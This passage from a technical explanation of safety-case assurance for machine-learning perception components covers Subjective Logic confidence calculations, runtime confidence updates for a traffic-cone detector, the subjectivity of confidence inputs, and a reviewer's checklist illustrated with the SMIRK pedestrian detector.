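In a small example, Herd and colleagues give each link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its supporting claim is true. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, the belief in the top goal is only 0.86, because each link adds uncertainty. With more realistic opinions about the evidence, the belief in the top goal falls to 0.74, with a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

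Combining opinions in the wrong way can hide an untested problem class. One goal in the example has no evidence, but this does not reduce confidence in the goal above it, because the method treats it as an optional second source of support. That would be wrong for fog and clear weather, since the detector must work in both. When the subgoals for all problem classes must hold, their opinions need to be multiplied. If one class has a belief of 0.95 and the other has no evidence, multiplication reduces the belief that both subgoals hold to about 0.32.

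Multiplying confidence levels across many classes lowers the overall confidence. If a team is 98% confident in each of 20 independent subgoals, it can be only 67% confident that all of them hold. The remaining 33% is the chance that at least one subgoal fails, not the chance that the component is dangerous, because a class that slightly exceeds its limit may hardly affect the total risk. The subgoals are also rarely independent, since they often rely on the same model, data set and annotators. Herd and colleagues recognise that shared evidence violates their assumptions and leave a systematic treatment to later work.

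#### Updating confidence during operation

Confidence should also change when the component behaves differently in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) updates confidence using safety performance indicators, which are measurements that have thresholds and relate to particular claims in the safety case. Its example is the traffic-cone detector from the earlier discussion of sample sizes.

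A monitor examines ten frames at a time in a simulator and records a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method gradually increases belief in the claim about the detector's performance when there are no violations, but immediately moves some of that belief to disbelief when violations occur.

The penalty is deliberately larger than simple counting would justify. Adding three failures and seven successes to the detector's 2,440 earlier results would lower its success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%, and a safety team needs a clearer warning than that. Because of the larger penalty, the updated value is better understood as an alarm than as the probability that the claim is true.

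The threshold must be chosen carefully, because a detector that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would never cause a violation. Confidence in its performance would keep rising even though its recall was only 60%. The simulator supplies the correct answers, but on a real road the monitor would need another sensor or a later review to find the missed cones. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent.

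#### The inputs are still judgements

The main objection to these methods is that their results depend on numbers people have to choose. Burton and Herd point out that quantitative methods need reliable confidence values as inputs, and that these values are themselves uncertain and subjective. In the worked example, nobody measured the 0.95 for each link. As a rough guide, three links at 0.95 preserve about 86% of the original belief, while three at 0.90 preserve about 73%. Two reasonable experts could therefore reach quite different results from the same evidence.

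Herd and colleagues suggest calculating the values from data where possible and otherwise asking experts in a structured way. This makes the judgements easier to inspect, but they are still needed. They also report that few practitioners use quantitative confidence methods, mainly because the methods take extra work and come with too little guidance.

The calculations are most useful for comparing parts of one argument. A team can change an input and see how much the result changes, which helps it decide whether to collect more foggy images or have someone check the labels. A calculated confidence above a number such as 0.9 does not by itself justify approving a component, since no one has established what value is sufficient.

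### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who did not build the argument can look for six common problems:

- **Gaps between classes.** Compare the classes with the ODD and the hazard analysis, then look for cases that belong to none of them. In SMIRK, this would reveal that the images contain no standing pedestrians. Check combinations as well, such as a partly visible child.
- **Metrics without targets.** For every reported number, ask what value would have made the component fail. SMIRK's 21.9% miss rate for partly visible pedestrians had no such value. The target should also be the same in the requirements and the test report.
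- **Targets without a derivation.** Trace each target back to an accepted risk or a physical limit. SMIRK's 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then checked that it worked in the simulator. That shows the target is achievable, but not that it is safe enough.
- **Evidence from the wrong conditions.** Check where the data came from, which version of the component the team tested and whether protective measures were switched on. SMIRK's detector misses far fewer nearby pedestrians without the anomaly detector, so results for the detector alone would make the complete component look better than it is.
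- **Unstated assumptions.** At each step, try to imagine that all the supporting claims are true and the conclusion is false. Any example that works reveals a missing claim, such as the one about labels in the pedestrian-box argument. Pay particular attention to independence, because a calculation can depend on it without mentioning it.
- **No plan for new types of failure.** Ask who investigates a failure that fits none of the classes, who can restrict or stop operation, and how the team would update the argument. The plan should include relabelling old data.

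A new class can also push the detector over its risk budget. If 1% of the train's obstacles appeared in snow and the detector missed half of them, those misses would amount to 0.5% of all obstacles, which is half of the total limit and five times the reserve for unlisted conditions. The team would have to improve the detector, tighten the limits for the other classes or stop using the detector in snow.
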